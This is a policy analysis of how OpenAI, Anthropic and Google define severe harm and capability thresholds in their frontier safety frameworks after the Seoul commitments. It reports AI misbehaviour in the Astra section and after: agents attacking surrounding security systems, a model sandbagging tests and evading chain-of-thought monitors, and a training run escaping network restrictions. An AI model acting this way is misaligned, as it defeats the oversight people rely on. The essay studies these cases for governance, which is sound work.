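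Days later, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but they have not said which incidents would justify using it. The Tribune contrasts the channel with the Cold War hotline, which worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like.

France then organised its own appeal. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that on 9 November governments and seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, supported independent evaluations covering malicious use and loss of control. These are broadly the two dangers the ministers had chosen in Seoul. The report mentions no thresholds, and the French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

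### Why governments have not agreed

Priorities changed after Seoul. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) contrasts the earlier summits' emphasis on frontier risks with India's focus on economic growth, inclusion and sustainability. Much of the Paris statement was already about access to AI, jobs and energy. Countries that cannot afford advanced AI have good reason to care about these subjects. But the Seoul Ministerial Statement also had long passages on innovation and sharing benefits with developing countries, and it still included a plan to set thresholds.

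The science was also immature, as the ministers acknowledged. In early 2026, the network's discussions still left open whether evaluations should use risk models, which explain how a capability could lead to real harm. Without such an explanation, it is hard to show that a capability makes a risk severe. Yet the ministers had called for "proactive measures" as well as more data. Three companies had already published thresholds based on the evidence available in May 2024, and governments could have proposed provisional ones of their own.

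In September 2026, President Donald Trump told the UN that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control", according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). He argued that a country with a large lead should not open its technology to its rival. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, replied that collective action is the best protection for the global commons, and suggested exploring a UN convention on AI safeguards. China's ambassador called for a global framework based on consensus. The American position is now a serious obstacle to any agreement, but these statements came long after the Paris deadline and cannot by themselves explain why governments missed it.

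A more moderate argument is that each country should set thresholds in its own law. Governments can enforce their own laws, and they tolerate different levels of risk in other industries. The Ministerial Statement refers to frameworks "in our respective jurisdictions", and at the November meeting Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. California, New York and the European Union have since defined large-scale harm in law.

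The weakness of this argument is that models cross borders. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article, points out that Chinese models with freely available weights are in use across Asia, Africa and Latin America, beyond the reach of rules that bind only Western developers. It recommends combining binding national laws with internationally agreed capability thresholds that would trigger testing before release. This combination seems sensible, since countries could agree on when a model needs testing and still differ on how much risk to accept. But the article's own precedent is discouraging, because UN experts on cybersecurity first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 norms for states, all voluntary.

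Companies have had to interpret "severe" without help from the governments that had planned to define it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' frameworks on how well they define the risk the company would tolerate, and every company scored below 25%. Their thresholds often relied on subjective words, and the paper gives "severe" as an example.

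## OpenAI: severe harm with a number attached

In April 2025, eleven months after Seoul, OpenAI published the second version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A footnote on the first page defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI explained that it had set this threshold high so that the worst dangers would get enough attention, and that it deals with many lesser harms by other means. Anthropic uses similar figures for what it calls catastrophic risk.

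### From "catastrophic risk" to "severe harm"

In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI defined "catastrophic risk" as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or "the severe harm or death of many individuals". The dollar figure is therefore older than the Commitments. The definition included existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. In 2025 OpenAI changed "many" to "thousands" and dropped the mention of existential risk, although a definition that starts at thousands of deaths still covers extinction.

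Both definitions contain the phrase "severe harm", but the 2023 definition used it for what might happen to each victim, such as a crippling injury, while the 2025 definition uses it for the disaster as a whole.

OpenAI did not explain the new term, and the change is not among the twelve listed in the second version. An appendix still makes the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that oversees the framework, responsible for weighing evidence about "catastrophic risk". OpenAI evidently treats the two terms as near-synonyms, so a reader who takes "severe" to be much milder than "catastrophic" will misunderstand the document.

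The 2025 definition is clearer in one respect, because it defines the harm separately from its likelihood. In 2023 OpenAI called a risk catastrophic if it could lead to a terrible outcome, however unlikely. The new definition leaves room for a limit on likelihood, but OpenAI never sets one. HSE's limit for large accidents includes a frequency as well as a number of deaths. OpenAI gives only a number of deaths, so it puts a figure on "severe" harm without saying how likely that harm must be for the risk to be "intolerable".

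The figures are also imprecise. The attack in the invented example, which kills 1,000 people, would probably fall just short of "thousands". The economic threshold is much harder to reach than the one for deaths. If we take the lowest reading of each, 2,000 deaths or $200 billion, the definition equates one death with $100 million of damage, whereas the British guidance for hazardous sites valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million.

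### Which dangers OpenAI tracks

OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria, including severity. There must be a plausible path from the AI capability to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to test for the capability. The harm must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, on the same scale or at the same cost with tools like those available in 2021. It must also either strike immediately or be impossible to remedy, so something that could kill thousands of people slowly, while there was still time to act, would not qualify.

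Three areas met the criteria in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research, partly because nobody can study nuclear weapons fully without classified information. It removed persuasion from the framework.

In 2023 OpenAI set a critical level for persuasion, defined as a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, and described such a model as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. In 2025 it removed persuasion from its framework, saying that it did not fit the criteria but not specifying which ones. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, and that it would handle the rest through its usage rules and investigations of influence operations. Goldman and Kahn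 (2025) drew attention to the removal in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to respond to persuasive AI but argued that OpenAI still has to do its part. He also put the argument to OpenAI's o3 model and got back a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as a subject for research. His objection is a good one. A weapon that can control a nation-state could plausibly kill thousands of people, so persuasion probably meets the severity criterion. It more likely fails other criteria because its effects are hard to measure and build up gradually.

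### High and Critical capability

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds in each area. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. The thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are below.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Harm OpenAI expects | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|---|
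| High | Give meaningful help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons | More frequent terrorist attacks with known weapons | Strong security during development, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process of making a biological threat without a person | Possibly millions of deaths, with few defences available | Safeguards during development too, and a halt to development until OpenAI has specified them |

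OpenAI uses a threat model to describe how someone could use the capability to do severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group approves the threat model, and OpenAI then designs tests based on it. For biological weapons, it tests whether a model can supply critical information at each of five stages, from the initial idea to the release of the weapon. It runs these tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, and compares the results with scores chosen in advance. The group can also ask for deeper studies, including laboratory trials, before it judges whether the model has reached the threshold.

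The framework never requires an estimate of how many attacks or deaths the model would add. The figure of thousands helps decide which dangers get a threshold, but the threshold's level depends on words such as "meaningful" and "significantly". Koessler and colleagues recommended deciding how much risk is acceptable and working back to a capability. OpenAI starts from a harm it wants to prevent and describes a capability that might lead to it, without deciding how much risk of that harm is acceptable.

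The baseline is more precise. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with what they could have done using the tools available in 2021, so a model can still meet the High threshold even if competitors' models already offer the same help.

OpenAI also changed the thresholds between the two versions. In 2023, a model that enabled anyone to make a known biological or chemical weapon counted as Critical. The 2025 version no longer lists that ability under Critical. It would presumably count as High, so OpenAI could release the model with safeguards. The cyber threshold became easier to reach. In 2023, a model had to find and exploit unknown flaws across all software projects, but in 2025 it only has to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems".

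### From a score to a judgement

Unlike most companies' frameworks, the 2023 framework stated a ceiling on the risk that remains after safeguards. OpenAI planned to grade each model low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them. It would release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards, and continue developing only those that scored high or below. OpenAI still cited the rule on development in February 2025, when it reported to the Paris summit on its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025), but it dropped the scores two months later.

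OpenAI now calls the old method flawed because it relied on repeating the capability tests on a model with safeguards. The criticism is fair because repeating those tests would not measure the benefit of safeguards such as identity checks. Under the new method, OpenAI lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, chooses safeguards for each, and decides how to check whether they work. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

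That phrase serves the same purpose as "adequately mitigated" in paragraph II and is hardly more precise. OpenAI claimed in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to have strengthened the requirements for what the phrase means in practice. The blog ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the standard for High models "super vague", since sufficiently minimising the risk would seem to be the right standard for any dangerous capability. The framework gives many examples of safeguards and ways to test them, but OpenAI warns against treating these as a definitive checklist.

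The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept the residual risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the advisory group and can act without it, although the board of directors can reverse leadership's decisions.

### If a rival releases a comparable model

The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to change its safeguards in response to a competitor. The clause applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it meets these conditions:

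- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning depends on marginal risk. In the invented example, a model without safeguards raises the expected toll from one death a year to ten. If a competitor has already released such a model, a second may add very little, because attackers already have the help they need. OpenAI could then relax its safeguards and still meet the first condition, even though the expected toll would remain at ten deaths a year.

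There is a reasonable case for this clause. Strict safeguards inconvenience legitimate users, and they achieve less when attackers can switch to another model. Requiring OpenAI to confirm what a competitor has done also avoids the danger Koessler and colleagues described, in which each company behaves recklessly because it expects the others to. But the clause lets the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone else, since OpenAI only has to stay somewhat more protective than that developer.

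Paragraph IV limits residual risk and makes no exception for competition. Paragraph II leaves open whether the thresholds measure marginal or total risk. OpenAI's clause is compatible with the limit if they measure marginal risk, but hard to reconcile with it if they measure total risk.

### GPT-6 Astra and the pauses before its release

OpenAI first applied the Critical threshold to a real model in 2026. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

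OpenAI's 2023 framework included a similar hypothetical scenario, in which forecasts gave six months' warning that a model would reach the critical level. The public warning about Astra came less than four weeks before its release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security controls and began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing.

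Other pauses followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for the latest models the company intended to release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were a significant number of other research tasks. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it checked.

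OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra its first model at the Critical level. Experts had tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

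OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but restricted its most advanced cyber abilities. A small group of testers got them first, and defenders were to get wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

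### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The framework sets out detailed controls only for High models. OpenAI expected to update it before any of its models reached Critical.

In August, OpenAI stopped only some training and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It could argue that it had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical, and that it was specifying the necessary controls as it went along. But it described the safeguards for Critical models in the same post where it announced that Astra was one. Outsiders had no published standard to check those safeguards against beforehand, and OpenAI had not published the update it had expected to make.

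OpenAI justifies the release by saying that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests that used tricks to get past its training, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other systems look for misuse that the model fails to refuse. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task, as its agents had done at Hugging Face. Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

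These are substantial improvements, and they address both misuse by people and unauthorised action by the model. But the figures measure the safeguards rather than the remaining risk. A refusal rate of 91.5% is not enough to estimate the likelihood of an attack costing hundreds of billions of dollars, which also depends on how many attackers try, how often they can repeat their attempts and how well the other defences work. OpenAI's posts announcing the designation and the release contain no such estimate.

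OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that one layer of protection is weaker because Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Some monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out, and Astra is better at controlling what appears there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI says this happened mainly when it instructed the model to hide, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules. That is reassuring about how Astra usually behaves, but it means the release depends more heavily on Astra behaving well.

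The Astra case supports reading paragraph II's threshold as a trigger. Restricting access did not make Astra less capable, so it was still a Critical model when OpenAI released it. Reaching the threshold obliged OpenAI to add safeguards, and OpenAI then decided the safeguards were enough. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI would have had to show that they brought Astra's score down to medium.

### Critics and the unfinished rewrite

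Some critics question whether OpenAI can be trusted to make this judgement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, just before Astra approached the Critical threshold. OpenAI says the team still exists. California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counted 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. These allegations concern the company as a whole and do not show that Astra's safeguards were inadequate.

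OpenAI's strongest reply is that it has stopped work when it thought the risk too high, even when stopping set it back. On 20 September, a model in training got round the company's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian report, dates the restart to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also cites the company's decision to hold back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Those decisions are better evidence of restraint than the release of Astra, although OpenAI again made the judgement itself.

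Outside evaluators may make such judgements easier to check. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR, which will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo Research, another of the four, will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable.

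The rules that the evaluators would check are still changing. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the document by 18 August. On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* to require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said that it was working on a framework to codify the practice. It has since introduced safety reviews at each stage from training to release, but does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by the end of November.

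OpenAI has also proposed thresholds for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on capability limits and prove that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would focus on whether developers can still monitor their models, an area where Astra did worse than its predecessor. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

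OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A common measure could help outsiders see when a model is approaching a limit, but someone would still have to work out how many deaths or how much financial damage a given score corresponds to.

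## Anthropic: catastrophic risk, and when the company would pause

Anthropic used the term "catastrophic risk" before the Seoul summit and kept it afterwards. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined it as the risk of "large-scale devastation" that an AI model directly causes and that would not have occurred without the model. Its examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By February 2026, the company had removed these figures from the definition. It had also dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, a pledge close to the one every signatory makes in paragraph IV.

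### A definition that lost its numbers

The 2023 policy opens with a warning that AI will bring "increasingly severe risks", but covers only catastrophic ones, at the extreme end of the spectrum. Anthropic left misinformation, bias and toxicity to its other work. It used "severe" loosely, to describe both risks to humanity's continued existence and harm to individuals.

In October 2024, Anthropic published the first version of its policy after Seoul, describing it as a commitment not to train or deploy models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep risks below acceptable levels. Anthropic repeated this description in version 2.2, of May 2025, and added that the policy helps to satisfy the Seoul Commitments. It was therefore using a policy on catastrophic harm to help meet a commitment about severe risks.

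Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In a footnote, Anthropic says catastrophic risk "refers generally to risks of the most severe potential harms from advanced AI", such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic uses the term in its plain meaning and addresses legal definitions in separate documents. The footnote is unchanged in version 3.4, of July 2026.

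An attack that killed 5,000 people would have been a catastrophe under the 2023 definition. It is unclear whether it would be one under the new definition, because it would not threaten humanity's survival and might not destabilise anything global. OpenAI had moved in the opposite direction ten months earlier, when it added "thousands" to its definition and removed existential risk.

### How CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 worked

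No test can measure how many deaths a model would cause, so Anthropic addressed catastrophic risk with capability thresholds, each tied to one of its numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Required safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them | ASL-3: protection against misuse, and against theft of the weights, by attackers other than states |
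| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state programme that already has expert teams, for example by designing new weapons | Anthropic expected to require ASL-4, which it planned to describe later |

Anthropic worried that at CBRN-3 many more people would become able to do this sort of damage, with no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much. The company tested models without their safety training because it assumed attackers might get round the safeguards or steal the weights. If it could not show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold, it would treat the model as having passed it.

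ASL-3 then required Anthropic to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to keep getting information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. If the safeguards were not ready, the company could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking answers on a subject. If the interim measures failed, it would withdraw the model, or delete the weights if it could not secure them. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely.

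The company activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It never clearly defined ASL-4, so CBRN-4 had a trigger but no settled response.

Version 3.0 replaced both thresholds with new ones for chemical and biological weapons and dropped radiological and nuclear weapons. The upper threshold was at first damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. In May 2026 Anthropic lowered it to damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Because COVID-19 killed millions of people, this threshold is still much higher than the thousands of deaths in the 2023 definition.

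The May revision also made the upper threshold more concrete. In Anthropic's current text, it depends on whether a team with, for example, millions of dollars and some recent PhD graduates could use the model to do work that would require one of a few hundred leading specialists if only the best AI models of 2023 were available. This wording still leaves room for disagreement, but less than a phrase like "substantially uplift".

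### Can anyone measure what a model "directly caused"?

The 2023 definition required the model to cause the damage directly. Anthropic plainly meant to include attacks such as a terrorist releasing a virus that a model helped to make, because it listed deliberate misuse as a source of catastrophic risk. Most people, though, would call the terrorist the direct cause. Anthropic excluded "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role", but did not say where direct damage ends. For example, if a cyberattack closes a port, the damage to the port is direct, but it is unclear whether the definition covers the losses of factories that then run out of parts.

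The damage also had to be something that would not have occurred without the model, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. In the invented example, the model raises the yearly chance of an attack from 0.1% to 1%. If an attack took place, someone who knew both figures could conclude only that there was a 90% chance that the model had made the difference. The test fails if two equally helpful models are on the market, because each developer could claim that the deaths would have occurred without its model, since the attacker could have used the other one.

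These problems mattered less in practice than they might have, because Anthropic used the definition to help choose which dangers to test for, not to grade models. One of its 2023 thresholds, for example, was a 50% success rate on a list of tasks related to a model copying itself and surviving without human help. But the company still had to judge how a test score related to thousands of deaths, and it gave no reason alongside the definition for choosing thousands rather than hundreds.

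The capability thresholds were also hard to measure. In a post explaining version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) admitted that they were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

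### What replaced the pledge to pause

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic told the 2023 Bletchley summit that its commitment to pause was perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". Version 3.0 of the policy instead separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3. The industry recommendations include security against well-resourced attackers, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

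The new version also introduced two kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists public goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (making models behave as intended). The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to report publicly on whether it meets them. In April, Anthropic (2026) recorded in its changelog that it had met two of them, by starting research projects on unusually strong security and by completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve safeguards.

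Every three to six months, Anthropic issues a Risk Report covering its publicly released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. In each report, it assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. This assessment is closer to the residual risk in paragraph IV than a capability threshold is, although Anthropic sets no ceiling for the remaining risk. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve any report in which the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models make its own risk relatively small.

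An appendix sets out when Anthropic promises to delay a model because of what its competitors are doing.

| Situation | What must be true | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed, unless it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
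| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor that has developed, or will soon develop, a highly capable frontier model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell, and delay development and deployment as needed until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement on its own, and could adopt it at comparable or lower effort or cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

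In version 3.0, a "highly capable" model was one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Since July 2026, a model has qualified if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

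A model could therefore help a novice make a biological weapon without being highly capable in this sense. Anthropic promises safeguards for such a model, but neither promise to delay would apply. Those promises also would not apply in the situation that worries Anthropic most, a close race in which at least one competitor with a highly capable model has weak safeguards.

In April 2026, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Any company has that freedom, so the addition describes Anthropic's intentions without committing it to anything.

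### The earlier exceptions

The old pledge always had an exception. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that the second version widened this exception considerably. It said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic had thus made its pledge conditional on competitors' behaviour within five months of signing the Commitments, and before OpenAI adopted its own adjustment clause.

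Williams and Freund still see a real change in 2026. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. It now starts with weaker promises about the future and strengthens them only if its rivals do the same or it has a clear lead. It has not lowered the safeguards already in place.

### Anthropic's case for the change

Anthropic argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers. It says that if it stopped development while others continued with weak safeguards, those others would set the pace of AI development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

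Some invented figures illustrate this argument. Suppose a careless rival's model adds nine expected deaths a year, while Anthropic's model, with safeguards, adds 0.9 against a company limit of 0.5. Under paragraph IV Anthropic should stop, which leaves the total at nine. But suppose that by continuing, it develops safeguards that the rival adopts, reducing the rival's figure to seven. The total is then 7.9, so Anthropic has made the world safer by exceeding its own limit. If its research reduces the rival's figure by only 0.5, the total rises to 9.4 and stopping would have been better. The argument therefore depends on the size of this benefit, which is at least as hard to estimate as the risk, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in a high estimate.

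Anthropic's other reasons were that ambiguous test results had weakened its case for asking governments and other companies to act, that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that some of the safeguards it had planned for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited RAND, an American research organisation, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

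Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They think it is better to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise that the company would not keep in practice. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

They nevertheless think that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public pledge would have attracted scrutiny, and pausing would have shown that the company took the danger seriously. A Risk Report in which Anthropic finds the risk too high but justifies release will not have the same effect. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and outside review of a Risk Report is required only in narrow circumstances. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has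 been able to request a review, which helps a little.

Others object to the broken promise itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many people had relied on the earlier commitments when making important decisions. The exception in the second version weakens this complaint only for people who had noticed the exception. Williams and Freund found that many had understood the pledge as binding and that Anthropic had not corrected them.

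### If the decision to stop depends on rivals

A competitor's model can reduce the marginal risk of another company's model, as OpenAI assumes in its adjustment clause, but it is much harder to see how a competitor's actions could make a risk of a given size tolerable. Anthropic took this view in 2023, when it excluded other companies' language models from the baseline for its safety levels. The fact that those models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

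Under version 3.0, Anthropic could judge the remaining risk from its own model to be high, conclude that stopping would make the world less safe, and continue. That would be hard to reconcile with paragraph IV, which makes the decision depend on the company's residual risk. Anthropic could reply that its threshold measures marginal risk, which paragraph II does not rule out. But its argument about losing influence would apply even if its model added a great deal of risk.

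Anthropic's promise to explain whether benefits justify the risk belongs in the middle, "tolerable" band of HSE's scheme, not the top, "intolerable" band. A company can consistently call the total risk from AI intolerable and still believe that its own withdrawal would not reduce that risk. But if it goes ahead, it is tolerating the risk from its own model, and "intolerable" no longer marks the point at which it will stop.

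Changing the policy did not in itself breach the Commitments, which accept that companies' approaches "may evolve" if they publish their reasons. Anthropic published its reasons on the day version 3.0 took effect. The Commitments tie this allowance to the evolving state of the science, which covers the ambiguous tests better than American politics or competition. Anthropic wrote in February, and again in July, that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so the conflict with paragraph IV was still hypothetical.

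Anthropic would prefer third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide whether each developer's safety arguments are good enough, so that no company has to choose between stopping alone and continuing with a risk it considers too high. Williams and Freund agree that competition is a real problem, but conclude that a company that believes this should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic has. They also think Anthropic could have promised more without requiring anything from its rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

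## Google, Microsoft and Amazon: severe harm without a number

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all aim to prevent severe harm, or something close to it, without stating how many deaths or how much damage that means. They describe what a dangerous model could do, and readers have to infer the damage from that. OpenAI gives figures, and Anthropic did until 2026.

None of the three companies' current frameworks puts a number on severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, dated 17 April, which was still the newest on the company's list at the end of July. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is a February revision of a document first published a year earlier. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* is undated, and the company does not appear to have revised it in 2026.

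### How Google finds its Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set them, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the smallest set of capabilities it would need for each.

Suppose a small group wants to release a virus. It can choose one from published papers and buy the equipment, but none of its members has the skill to grow the virus. A model that can only summarise papers would make little difference, whereas one that could coach a beginner through the laboratory work might make the attack possible. The ability to coach is therefore the minimal capability for this path, and the company can test for it.

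Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level so that a model does not reach that level unnoticed between assessments. Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, the company prepares a safety case, an argument, which others can assess, that the remaining risk is acceptable. An "appropriate governance function" inside Google makes the decision. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, criticizes the framework for not specifying who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

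The method depends on knowing which outcomes are severe. Google does not disclose which outcomes it counts as severe, so outsiders cannot tell whether it considered a path that ends in 50 deaths and ruled it out, or never considered it.

### "Additional expected harm at severe scale"

A model reaches Google DeepMind's critical level for CBRN weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The definition of the critical level for cyberattacks ends with the same phrase.

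Google's definition of severe harm is close to circular. The critical levels mark the point where the risk of severe harm begins, but a model reaches those levels by adding harm "at severe scale". The definition for CBRN weapons refers to "reference scenarios", which might have clarified what "severe" means, but the framework doesn't describe them. Google DeepMind (2025) claimed to have "sharpened" its definitions in version 3.0, and version 3.1 added a glossary, but neither version explains "severe".

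The word "expected" is also a difficulty because it seems to require an estimate of likelihood, which capability thresholds usually avoid. The phrase also has two possible meanings, like "severe risks" in paragraph II. In the invented example, the model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people from 0.1% to 1%, which adds nine expected deaths a year. Suppose that severe harm begins at 1,000 deaths.

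If "at severe scale" describes the expected harm, this model is far below the critical level, which would require 1,000 additional expected deaths a year. If the phrase describes the attack, the model reaches the level, but so does one that raises the chance of an attack from 0.1% to 0.11%. The second meaning is more plausible for a company worried about rare disasters, but it needs a minimum increase to be workable, and Google does not give one.

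Google can apply its critical levels for AI research without first deciding how much harm would follow. A model reaches the higher level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Google can check this against its own staff and budgets.

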